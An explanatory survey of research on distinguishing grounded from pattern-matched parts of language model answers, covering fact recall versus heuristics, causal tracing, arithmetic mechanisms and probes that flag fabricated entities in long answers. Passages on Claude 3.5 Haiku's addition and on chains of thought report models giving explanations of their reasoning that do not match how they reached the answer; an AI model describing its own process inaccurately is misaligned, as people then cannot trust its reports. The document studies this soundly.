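# Telling grounded from pattern-matched parts of a language model's answer

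## What does it mean for one part of an answer to be grounded and another pattern-matched?

A language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from everything before it. A single answer can mix numbers copied from a document, results of arithmetic, facts stored during training, and statements based only on a familiar pattern. Because all of these are written in the same fluent prose, researchers have looked for ways to tell how the model arrived at each part.

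An invented answer illustrates the problem. Suppose a user supplies a museum's attendance sheet, asks how May and June went, and gets this back:

> The museum had 4,318 visitors in May. Adding June's 3,794 gives 8,112 for the two months. The museum is in Oslo, the capital of Norway. Free admission tends to raise attendance (Halvorsen and Lund, "Pricing the Small Museum", 2017).

Suppose also that the model copied the May figure from the sheet, worked out the total, and recalled from training that Oslo is the capital of Norway. The cited work does not exist, and the model made up the reference from two Norwegian surnames, a plausible title and a plausible year.

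A *segment* is any part of an answer that one judges separately. A segment is *grounded* if its content depends on the calculation, document or specific fact that it reports, meaning that the content would change if what it reports were different. It is *pattern-matched* if a shallow cue, a frequent continuation or a memorized template mainly produced it, whether or not it is true. For example, if the sheet had put May at 4,618, the answer would have given 4,618 and a total of 8,412. The reference does not depend on any fact about Halvorsen and Lund in this way.

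A segment's *provenance* is how the model produced it, and readers cannot see it. *Truth for Believable AI* (2026) points out that nothing in a model's surface behaviour separates knowledge from guess, or retrieval from inference. In *Towards Computational Provenance*, Belay (2026) trained small networks on an arithmetic task in which different internal paths lead to the same answer, and had to build in a subtle statistical mark to make the path detectable from the text. Ordinary answers carry no such mark, and the type of claim does not reliably show its provenance. If the museum's sheet had a row of totals, the model might have copied 8,112 instead of calculating it.

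### Provenance, truth and confidence

A pattern-matched segment can be true. In *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024) use the prompt "Astrid Lindgren was born in", which a model completes with "Sweden". The model may have stored that fact about the author, but it may also have relied on her Swedish-sounding name or guessed a country correctly by chance. A grader who only marks answers right or wrong would give the same mark in all three cases.

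A real calculation can also give a wrong result. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested the model Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems, each adding three ten-digit numbers. The model mostly got the column sums right and made its errors in the carry. Wen and colleagues propose that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and in effect rounds it down, so a little noise near a whole number can change the digit. In the museum's sum, the tens column adds to 10 and the units column to 12, so the quantity carried into the hundreds column is 10/10 + 12/100 = 1.12, which rounds down to 1. If noise pushed the estimate below 1, the model would write 8,012. That total would be false but still grounded, because the model would have reached it by adding the two numbers, though incorrectly.

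Larger models make errors that look similar from outside. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) had models from 2025 add two numbers of up to 100 digits. Most wrong answers fitted one of two slips in long addition, either shifting one number sideways or mishandling a carry where a column came to 9 or 10. These slips accounted for 87.9% of the errors of Claude Opus 4.1, 92.4% of those of Gemini 2.5 Pro and 62.9% of those of GPT-5. The pattern is consistent with a flawed calculation, but because the evidence comes from answers alone, it does not establish what happened inside the models.

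Confidence is also distinct from grounding. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" occur together so often in training text that the association between them can complete a true sentence or a false one. (The paper's example of a true sentence has Obama studying in Chicago. He actually taught there, but the argument still holds.) A model that writes "Barack Obama was born in Chicago" is drawing on a strong association that isn't about where he was born.

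Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, measured how often models give wrong answers with high certainty to questions they can answer correctly. They took questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then changed the wording around each question until the model answered wrongly. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, between 9% and 43% of these errors came with high certainty, so a confidence threshold would miss many of them.

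A document can support an answer that the model did not take from it. In an example from *Context or Knowledge* (Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026), a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" whether the accompanying document names Paris or discusses Canada. Even when the document names Paris, the model may not have used it. Support is also distinct from truth. As Belikova and Rykov (2026) note in *Mycelium*, a claim can be correct yet absent from the source, or faithful to a source that is wrong.

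### Where recalled facts belong

Many researchers use "grounded" more narrowly. *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (Monea, Peyrard and colleagues, 2023) counts an answer as grounded only if it follows the text in the prompt. If the prompt says the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the grounded answer is "Rome", even though the model could correctly recall "Paris" from training. Google's test suite, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), also scores grounding in a supplied document separately from recall without one. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% on grounding and 30.6% on recall, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and 76.4%.

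The definition above is wider because it counts *exact fact recall* as grounded in *parametric memory* (what a model stores in its weights from training), provided the answer depends on both the subject and the relation. "Oslo" qualifies if it depends on Norway and on the question being about a capital. "Chicago" as Obama's birthplace fails because the model would give much the same answer if asked where he taught. "Sweden" for Astrid Lindgren is harder to classify. Swapping in a Korean name would change the answer even if the model were only reacting to how names sound, so the change is weak evidence of fact recall. An invented Swedish name is a better test. If it also yields "Sweden", the cue is enough to produce the answer, and the model may never have needed the fact. Answering from such a cue is *heuristic recall*, which counts as pattern-matched.

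Philosophers have long wanted a definition of knowledge that excludes lucky guesses, but they haven't agreed on one. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) retell the case of a man who mistakes a dog in a field for a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There is one, but he can't see it. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, but he is right by luck. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists and found that the two groups preferred different definitions of knowledge.

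Where to draw the boundary is a choice that depends on the use. Someone building a tool to answer questions from a company's files has good reason to prefer the narrow definition, since for that tool an answer from memory is a fault even when it is correct. Someone who wants to know whether "Oslo" and "Halvorsen and Lund" came about in the same way needs the wide one. The drawback of the wide definition is that users can't check a model's memory as they can a document, and that memory may also contain errors that were in the training text.

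### How large a segment to judge

A *token* is the unit in which a model reads and writes, usually a word or part of one. Checking an answer token by token shows exactly where an error is, and software can do it while the answer is still being written. But a token is rarely true or false on its own. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "born in 2002", where only the final "02" may be wrong, and only as part of a claim about when a particular person was born.

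Obeso and colleagues chose to judge *entities* (names, dates, places, citations). An entity has a clear start and end in the text, and a checker can judge it before the sentence ends. But this method misses false relations between real things, as in "Oslo is the capital of Sweden". Mathematical working often has no entities at all, so Obeso and colleagues had to give the entire solution one score, that of its most suspicious token.

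A *claim* is a statement that one can check against evidence, which makes it the natural unit for judging truth, but it is less useful for locating an error. *Enoki* (Rykov, Ionov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a source that says the enoki mushroom grows in China and an answer that places it in "northern China". Rejecting the full claim marks the whole sentence as wrong when only "northern" is unsupported. The paper's method checks "cultivated in China" first and "cultivated in northern China" second, then marks only what the longer version added. The result depends on how the sentence is split, because software that drops a date or a qualifier ends up checking a claim that isn't in the answer.

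Many models write reasoning text, called a *chain of thought*, before a final answer. The usual unit for this text is the *reasoning step*. We can ask whether the final answer depends on a particular step, a question that makes little sense for a name. But a single step can have several provenances, for example when it copies two numbers from a document, adds them and rounds the result.

The choice of unit also distorts comparisons between methods. Belikova and Rykov scored one prediction of where an answer went wrong against markings at the character, word, entity and sentence levels. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

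### Inside the model

Most language models are *transformers*. A transformer turns each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, often several dozen. The list that represents a token at a given layer is its *hidden state*. Each layer adds two things to it. *Attention* brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, or *MLP*, transforms what has gathered at that one position. Monea and colleagues write this compactly. For token k at layer l,

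h(k, l) = h(k, l − 1) + a(k, l) + m(k, l)

where h is the hidden state, a is what attention adds and m is what the MLP adds. Attention computes a from the previous layer's hidden states for token k and all the tokens before it. The MLP computes m from a(k, l) + h(k, l − 1) and looks at no other position.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks the most likely token or samples one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. These *next-token probabilities* are the simplest measure of a model's confidence, but they measure confidence in the next token rather than in the claim itself.

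Cheang and colleagues summarize earlier research on how a language model recalls a fact. Given "Barack Obama was born in the city of", the early layers add information about Obama to the name's hidden states. Attention in the middle layers carries this information to the last token of the prompt, and the upper layers select "Honolulu".

### Probes, interventions and attribution

A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's hidden states. The researcher collects hidden states from many answers, labels each one (as fabricated or sound, for example) and fits a weight to each number in the hidden state. The simplest form, which Obeso and colleagues use, computes p = σ(w · h + b), where h is the hidden state, w is the set of weights, b is a constant and σ is a function that converts the result into a probability. Probes can detect an answer's source as well as its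 errors. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026), a linear probe could distinguish answers driven by the prompt from those driven by parametric memory.

A successful probe shows that information is present in the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Wen and colleagues could read from the same hidden state both the correct digit and the wrong digit that the model went on to write.

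Researchers test what the output depends on with an *intervention*, in which they change the input, the written text or the hidden states and see whether the output changes. Cheang and colleagues block attention from the subject's name and measure how far the next-token probabilities shift. Monea and colleagues run the model normally, run it again with the subject's tokens replaced, and then restore selected hidden states from the normal run. If the original answer becomes likely again, the restored states helped produce it.

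Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, define provenance by an intervention because nobody can observe it directly. They replace a value throughout the supplied passages with a false one and ask the question again. A model that repeats the old value was answering from memory. This test gives a clear label without guessing at the model's inner workings, but the label strictly applies only to the altered case. If a model says "Tokyo" after the document is changed to say "Tokyo", it follows documents that contradict its memory. When the document and memory agreed on "Paris", either could have been enough to produce the answer, or both could have contributed.

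*Attribution* traces an output to parts of the input, parts of the model or items in the training data. A simple version removes one passage at a time from the prompt and measures how much less likely the answer becomes. This method also has trouble when sources agree, because removing a passage changes little if the model would give the same answer from memory.

### Scoring a detector

Most detectors give each segment a number and leave the cut-off to the user. The usual summary of their quality is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose that a detector of pattern-matched segments gave these scores to five pieces of the museum answer:

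| Segment | Provenance | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Halvorsen and Lund | pattern-matched | 0.9 |
| 8,112 | grounded | 0.6 |
| 2017 | pattern-matched | 0.4 |
| 4,318 | grounded | 0.3 |
| Oslo | grounded | 0.1 |

Two pattern-matched and three grounded segments make six pairs. "Halvorsen and Lund" outscores all three grounded segments. "2017" outscores 4,318 and Oslo but not 8,112. The detector ranks five pairs of six correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. (A tie would count as half.)

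The AUROC does not depend on how rare the positive cases are. If the answer had ten grounded segments at each of the three grounded scores, thirty in all, the AUROC would still be 5/6. But a cut-off low enough to catch "2017" would then flag twelve segments, ten of them wrongly. Abbas and colleagues ran into this problem. Claims from memory were so uncommon in their data that acting on their best detector's signal did not make the citations more honest.

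## Is there a real difference inside the model between working something out, recalling it and guessing?

Researchers have found measurable differences inside language models between calculating, recalling and guessing, especially between recalling a fact and answering from a cue. But the differences are clearest in examples that researchers picked as pure cases, and more than one process can contribute to a single token. A model runs every token through the same layers in the same order, so these three human categories need not correspond to separate processes inside it.

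### Separating recall from guesswork

Early research on factual recall looked only at correct answers and treated each one as recall. The Astrid Lindgren example shows the problem with that. Saynova and colleagues therefore devised PRISM, a method that sorts a model's completions with three tests before anyone examines its hidden states.

The fact-completion test checks whether the prompt calls for a fact and whether the prediction is of the right type, such as a place after "was born in". In the confidence test, a prediction passes if it is among the model's top three for at least five phrasings of the prompt, and counts as a guess if it appears there for only one.

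The heuristics test checks for cues that could have led the model to the answer even if it didn't know the fact. One filter checks whether the answer repeats part of the subject's name, and another uses a prompt to find out where the model associates that name with being common. A third replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it" and checks whether the model still ranks the same answer highly. These filters miss some cues, so Saynova and colleagues also used Wikipedia page views to estimate whether a model had memorized facts about the subject.

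The tests define four groups, shown here with examples from GPT-2 XL:

| Group | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Ordinary sentences that don't call for a fact | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" |
| Guesswork | Unstable answers about obscure subjects | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in" → "Russia" (the right answer is Berlin) |
| Heuristic recall | Stable answers about invented subjects, with one detectable cue | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of" → "Japan" |
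| Exact fact recall | Stable, correct answers about well-known subjects, with no detectable cue | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" |

PRISM collects only unambiguous examples, so it would probably leave out Lindgren. The filter discards the completion if her name alone suggests Sweden, even when the model has also stored the fact. The filters are also imperfect, since they found no cue in 1,771 confident answers that GPT-2 XL gave about invented subjects. In one, the model linked "Nina Schopenhauer" with philosophy, possibly because of the philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer.

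Saynova and colleagues also audited CounterFact, a set of factual prompts that many earlier studies had used. Of the 1,209 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, 510 contained a cue that could explain the answer. About 365 concerned subjects so obscure that the model had probably not memorized the fact, and roughly 172 had both problems. That left about 478 likely cases of exact recall. Some of those may still be guesses, because CounterFact has only one phrasing per fact and the confidence test needs more. But the presence of a cue doesn't prove that the model used it, so the 510 prompts are doubtful cases rather than proven uses of a heuristic.

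### Tracing a recalled fact

To see whether the four groups differ inside the model, Saynova and colleagues used *causal tracing*, which Meng and colleagues had introduced in 2022. It works like the restoration test of Monea and colleagues, except that the researcher adds random noise to the subject's tokens instead of replacing them. The result is the share of the lost probability that returns after restoring one internal state:

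recovered share = (P_restored − P_noisy) / |P_clean − P_noisy|

Suppose a model gives "Singapore" a probability of 0.6, noise lowers it to 0.1, and restoring one state raises it to 0.4. Restoring that state has recovered 0.3 of the lost 0.5, or 60%.

For exact fact recall, the recovered share peaked in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject's name. Earlier studies found the same peak and interpreted it as the place where the model looks up the fact. Guesses and generic text showed no such peak and depended more on late layers at the last token of the prompt. For heuristic recall, no single position was decisive.

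Blocking attention also affected the groups differently. When Saynova and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the subject's tokens, the probability of the answer fell by up to about 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesses and 7% for generic text. It hardly changed for heuristic recall, which is surprising because those answers supposedly depend on how a name sounds. The paper only partly explains this weak effect.

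Averaging can hide these differences. When the researchers mixed exact recall, heuristic recall and guesses in equal parts, the middle-layer peak reappeared, although two-thirds of the examples did not show it on their own. A study that averages over all correct answers could therefore find a "recall mechanism" that played no part in many of them.

Saynova and colleagues then trained a small classifier to identify each example's group from the causal-tracing results. It was right about 73% to 78% of the time, against 25% for chance. With GPT-2 XL, it mistook 52 of 250 exact recalls for heuristics. This accuracy may overstate how well the method works, because the heuristic examples all use invented names and the exact recalls all use well-known ones. The classifier may partly be detecting whether the name is familiar.

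PRISM dates from 2024 and covers only GPT-2 XL and two sizes of Llama 2. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) applied causal tracing to 17 models, some of them newer. Early MLPs mattered most in the GPT and Llama families, but attention in the earliest layers mattered more in models built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Qwen result appeared only when the researchers set the attention output to zero; replacing it with its noisy version had little effect. They also used correctly completed CounterFact prompts, so their results may mix recall with heuristics, the problem Saynova and colleagues criticized. Still, the difference between families means that a sign of recall found in one model can't be assumed to apply to another.

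### How a model adds 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds numbers. They used *attribution graphs*, which partially map the internal *features* that led to an output token. A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can often label with a concept, such as "a number ending in 6".

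Given 36 + 59, the model follows two paths at once. One adds something near 36 to something near 60 and estimates a sum near 92. The other handles the last digits, using a feature for "6 + 9" that supports answers ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it gave the method that schools teach, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1 and then add the tens. But the attribution graph for the 95 in that conversation had the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while its ability to add developed separately. The total is therefore grounded in the two numbers, but the explanation is pattern-matched. It describes a valid way to reach 95 and would probably have been the same whatever had happened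 inside the model.

The "6 + 9" feature also appears where a reader would not expect a sum. In one example, the model had to supply the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. It added 36 to 1959, the year before the journal began, and got 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for "9 + 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. From the text alone, a reader would assume that the model either remembered the year or made it up.

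This calculation also involves recall, because the "6 + 9" feature works like an entry in a memorized addition table. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found a similar mixture in four other models, including Llama 3 at 8 and 70 billion parameters. Individual neurons responded to simple numerical patterns. For example, one neuron responds to 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180. Each neuron slightly raises the scores of answers that fit its pattern, and 158 gets the highest score because it fits many of these patterns. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and distinguish it from both a general algorithm and memorized answers.

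The researchers tested the idea on Llama 3 8B by switching neurons off. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce most correct answers, and 91% of these neurons matched a pattern that the researchers could describe. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on prompts that fitted it by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95%. Accuracy on other prompts usually fell less. The drop was only partial, as one would expect if several patterns support each answer.

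The word "heuristic" is a little misleading here. The combined answer counts as grounded because it depends on both numbers and on the operation, even though a neuron that responds only to even numbers is using a shallow cue, much like a model that guesses a birthplace from a name. Nikankin and colleagues studied models that read several digits as one token, and they warn that models that read digits singly may use other methods. Wen and colleagues found a method closer to the schoolbook procedure in Qwen3-4B, with column sums and carries.

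### Two routes to "Austin"

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to support "Austin". The researchers then tested this two-step path in the model itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the intermediate step influenced the answer, but Lindsey and colleagues report that a shortcut operating alongside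 it also supported "Austin".

The model then partly reasoned its way to "Austin" and partly recalled it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two-step path adds 4 points to the score of "Austin", the shortcut adds 2, and the best rival token scores 3. "Austin" wins 6 to 3. Without the shortcut it would still win 4 to 3, but without the two-step path it would lose 3 to 2. The model's answer depends on the two-step path, even though the shortcut contributed a third of the score.

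Now suppose that the rival scores only 1. Either path alone is then enough, so switching off one at a time never changes the answer. A researcher who looked only at the final word might conclude that neither path mattered. Measuring how much each path contributes is more informative, and it makes provenance a matter of degree even within one token. "Sweden" could likewise get some support from a stored fact about Lindgren and some from her name.

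Each path's exact share is hard to measure in a real model, because the effect of one path can depend on another and the maps are incomplete. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The Dallas example shows that such mixtures occur, but not how common they are.

### The search for a general dividing line

Tracing individual answers takes a lot of work. If reasoning and recall differed in some consistent way, a single measurement might separate them everywhere. Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, proposed one. They took questions that call mainly for reasoning, such as mathematics problems, and questions that call mainly for memory, such as trivia. They recorded the hidden state at the last token of each question and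 subtracted one average from the other:

r = mean h(reasoning questions) − mean h(memory questions)

The result, r, is a direction in the space of hidden states. A question's position along it serves as a score. In Llama 3 8B, this score had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings of how much reasoning each question needed. Programming tasks, which need both reasoning and recall, scored near the middle.

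Hong and colleagues also pushed hidden states along this direction, towards the reasoning side for reasoning questions and towards the memory side for memory questions. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on reasoning questions from the MMLU-Pro test rose from 29.2% to 44.7%. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it rose only from 61.9% to 63.5%. Pushing hidden states along the direction can therefore improve performance, but this does not prove that the model switched from recalling answers to working them out.

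The direction may also reflect the subject matter. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested Qwen3-0.6B on 400 questions, half mathematical and half factual, matched for length. A single direction separated the two halves with an AUROC of 1.00, but a simple classifier that used only the words in the questions reached 0.99. Mathematics problems and trivia use different vocabulary, so near-perfect separation is weak evidence of how the model produces its answers. Nabi then compared the model with a version further trained with reinforcement learning. The two halves were still separable, but the direction had changed substantially (the average cosine similarity was 0.45, where 1 would mean no change). A detector built for one version of a model might therefore fail on the next.

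A more basic problem is that Hong and colleagues take their measurement before the model writes anything, so the whole answer gets one score. In the museum example, the calculated total and the invented reference would get the same score.

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for the difference in the model's weights instead. A model's *loss* measures its prediction error, and *curvature* measures how steeply the loss rises when the weights change in a given direction. Mechanisms that many inputs share have high curvature on average across a large sample of text. A memorized passage may depend sharply on particular weights, but different passages depend on different weights, so their effects mostly average out. Low-curvature parts of the weights should therefore contain much of what the model has memorized.

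Merullo and colleagues removed low-curvature parts from three layers of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, and measured how much of each ability remained:

| Task | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied document | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a document | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

The order of these results is hard to reconcile with a simple contrast between reasoning and memory, because mathematics suffered more than factual recall even though Hong and colleagues had classed it as reasoning. An example from GSM8K helps explain why. The problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities. After the edit, the model wrote the same working as before and correctly found 20, 80 and 160 sheep, but gave their sum as 220 instead of 260. A single solution can thus rely on widely shared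 mechanisms for its plan and on much more specialized ones for its arithmetic.

Merullo and colleagues do not know whether the damaged arithmetic was memorized or whether it used precise structures that few other tasks need, since low curvature fits both explanations. The effect on factual recall also varied. Accuracy barely changed on common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% on company chief executives. Curvature therefore seems to track how widely a mechanism is used, which is related to memorization but isn't the same thing. The method also averages over many texts, so it can't be used to label a particular claim.

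### Reasoning or "approximate retrieval"?

Researchers also disagree about models that write long chains of thought before they answer. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University proposes that these models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. In his view, a model has learned from many examples what reasoning steps look like, and it combines similar steps into a plausible result. The written reasoning makes a useful continuation more likely, but it doesn't have to describe how the model reached its answer. Kambhampati compares it to people mumbling to themselves to jog their memory, and he points to experiments in which wrong or irrelevant reasoning text did not lower accuracy.

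*Thinking to Recall* (2026) describes an effect called *factual priming* that fits part of this account. When models reasoned about factual questions, they rarely wrote a derivation of several steps. More often, they listed possible answers or mentioned related facts. Giving a model only those related facts helped it recall the answer, even with reasoning switched off. Here the written reasoning serves as a memory aid, though the content of the facts seems to matter more than Kambhampati's comparison implies. The finding concerns factual questions, so it doesn't show that models solve mathematics problems in the same way.

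Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the sceptical view. He was responding to a 2025 Apple paper, which reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on surprisingly simple puzzles. Bubeck says the collapse came from a training quirk in now-obsolete models, and that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. He also says that OpenAI's model reasons as a human would. In May 2026 one of the company's models solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics that had no finished solution for the model to retrieve.

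Kambhampati does not dispute that success, and his account allows for it, since a model could assemble a new proof from familiar steps. Bubeck's reply answers Apple's claim about what models fail to do, but it doesn't explain how they succeed, because an algorithm and a very large stock of examples could both produce a correct answer. Much of the sceptical evidence comes from small open models, and the researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accept that it may not apply to the newest systems. Outsiders can't easily check, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw chains of thought. The studies of addition and of Dallas don't settle the matter either, since they concern short answers that a model produces without written reasoning.

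Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute accepts that written reasoning makes models more accurate, but says that the text may not reflect what happens inside them and that much of it can be removed without harm. She thinks how much this matters depends on what the model is used for. She cites AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting protein structures, which is valuable even though nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it relies on. She still wants models to be right for the right reasons, so that people can trust them on questions whose answers are hard to check.

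## Can a probe mark the fabricated parts of a long answer as it is written?

A probe can flag many of the fabricated names, dates and citations in a long answer while the model is still writing, but it misses some and flags some correct ones. Obeso and colleagues showed this for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Most earlier work on detecting *hallucinations*, plausible but false statements by a model, dealt with short answers to trivia questions, where one label covers the whole answer. A long answer mixes correct and fabricated details, so training a probe on it requires a label for each detail.

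### Labelling the answers

To draw out fabrications, Obeso and colleagues started from LongFact, an existing set of 2,280 questions, and built LongFact++, which is ten times as large. Most of its questions concern narrow topics in fields such as medicine, law and history. The others ask for biographies, texts with references, or the facts of landmark American court cases, since the models often declined to answer questions about less famous cases. Each prompt also asked for as many specific details as possible, such as names, dates and numbers.

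Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the entities in each answer, searched the web for evidence and labelled each entity "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". To count as supported, an entity had to be both real and correct in its sentence. Obeso and colleagues treated the other two labels as fabricated, so a true detail counted as a fabrication if the search couldn't confirm it. Claude occasionally annotated statements that weren't in the answer, so they discarded any label whose text they couldn't match to it.

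Half of the marked spans were no longer than five tokens. Some were longer because the error was in a relation between real things. In "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946", for example, the academy exists but the election may not have happened. Claude tended to mark the whole phrase in such cases, so the labels cover some false relations as well as invented entities.

### Training the probe

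The probe reads each token's hidden state about 95% of the way up the stack of layers, which is layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. For token i, with hidden state h(i), it applies the linear formula given earlier:

p(i) = σ(w · h(i) + b)

Here p(i) is the estimated probability that the token belongs to a fabricated entity. The model already computes h(i), so the probe adds almost no computation and can score each token as soon as it appears.

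Training adjusts w and b to reduce a loss, and the choice of loss matters because each label covers a whole span. Suppose a model generates "born in 2002" as four tokens, "born", "in", "20" and "02", when the correct year is 2005. The span is labeled "fabricated", but only "02" is wrong. A loss that compared every token with the label would push the probe to give high scores to "born" and "in" as well, even though the same words introduce correct years elsewhere.

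Obeso and colleagues therefore added a term that looks only at the highest score in the span:

- if the entity is fabricated, the penalty is −ln(highest score)
- if the entity is supported, the penalty is −ln(1 − highest score)

Suppose the four tokens score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. The penalty is −ln 0.9, or about 0.1, because the probe has found the error. Penalizing each token separately would give a total of about 6.3, nearly all of it for low scores on harmless tokens. If the year had been correct, the penalty for the same scores would be −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, because one high score is enough to cause a false alarm. To keep the penalty low, the probe therefore has to score at least one token high in a fabricated entity and every token low in a supported one.

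Early in training, the loss depends mainly on token-by-token comparisons, which give the probe plenty of feedback and keep training stable. The weight then shifts gradually to the highest score, so the probe can focus on the token that reveals the error.

### What the probe detected

To test the probe, Obeso and colleagues gave each entity the score of its highest-scoring token. They also trained a version with *low-rank adapters* (LoRA), small sets of extra weights inserted into the language model's layers. For comparison they used *semantic entropy*, which measures how much the meaning varies when the model generates the same passage several times. These are the AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B:

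| Test | Linear probe | Probe with adapters | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual answers) | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
| HealthBench (long medical answers) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.79 |

The TriviaQA scores probably overstate performance, because Obeso and colleagues removed borderline cases by keeping only questions that the model answered correctly in all five attempts or wrongly in all five. With the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, the linear probe scored slightly below semantic entropy on MATH (0.845 against 0.852) and below a simple measure of uncertainty about the next token on TriviaQA (0.918 against 0.938). The advantage of probes was clearest in long answers.

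An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many errors. The probe with adapters caught 72% of the fabricated entities on LongFact, at a cut-off that wrongly flagged 10% of the supported ones. At those rates, in an answer with 15 fabricated and 40 supported entities, it would catch about 11 of the fabricated entities, miss 4 and wrongly flag 4 supported ones.

Obeso and colleagues also tried using the scores to stop the model before it gave a wrong answer. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the system replaced an answer with a statement that it didn't know the answer whenever any token scored above 0.5. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.9% to 50.4%, but the share it answered fell from 76.1% to 19.1%. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 55 to 9 and correct answers from about 21 to 10. Obeso and colleagues consider the loss of half the correct answers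 too large for practical use.

Another drawback of adapters is that they change the model the probe is supposed to monitor. Without a constraint, they lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 70.9% to 63.4%. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions raised the score to 71.2%, and the detector's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890. A linear probe avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's weights.

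### Transfer to other kinds of answer

Short answers are much cheaper to label than long ones, but linear probes trained only on short answers transferred poorly to long ones in tests with Llama 3.1 8B. They scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap. Probes trained on long answers transferred better, scoring within 0.05 of specialized probes on short answers.

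The probes also worked on text from other models. Obeso and colleagues trained probes with adapters on five models and ran each probe's model over the answers of the other four. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own answers. Larger models were better detectors, but answers written by larger models were harder to judge. Obeso and colleagues suggest that a small model may not know enough to recognize some true details in a larger model's answer.

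The result on MATH is more surprising, since the training data contained no labelled mathematics. But each solution received only one score, so the test shows that the probe can often distinguish wrong solutions from correct ones, not that it can find the step where a solution went wrong.

### Errors in the labels

All these scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which are imperfect. Obeso and colleagues had a person check 50 entities without seeing the labels, and the person agreed with Claude on 84%. Because the sample is small, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 71% to 92%.

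A stricter test of Claude's labels used Wikipedia passages that a language model had rephrased and seeded with known errors. Claude found 729 of the 904 errors, or 80.6%, and wrongly flagged as errors 15.8% of the unchanged entities it labeled. Real answers may be harder to label than these passages, because facts from Wikipedia are easy to look up.

Labelling a sound entity as fabricated harms the probe more than missing a fabrication. Claude correctly labelled every inserted error it marked, so it missed errors only by leaving them unmarked. Training treats an unmarked fabrication as background text and penalises the probe for flagging it. Obeso and colleagues limited this harm by giving tokens inside marked entities ten times the weight of background tokens. A sound entity wrongly labelled as fabricated carries the full weight and pushes the probe to flag similar details in future.

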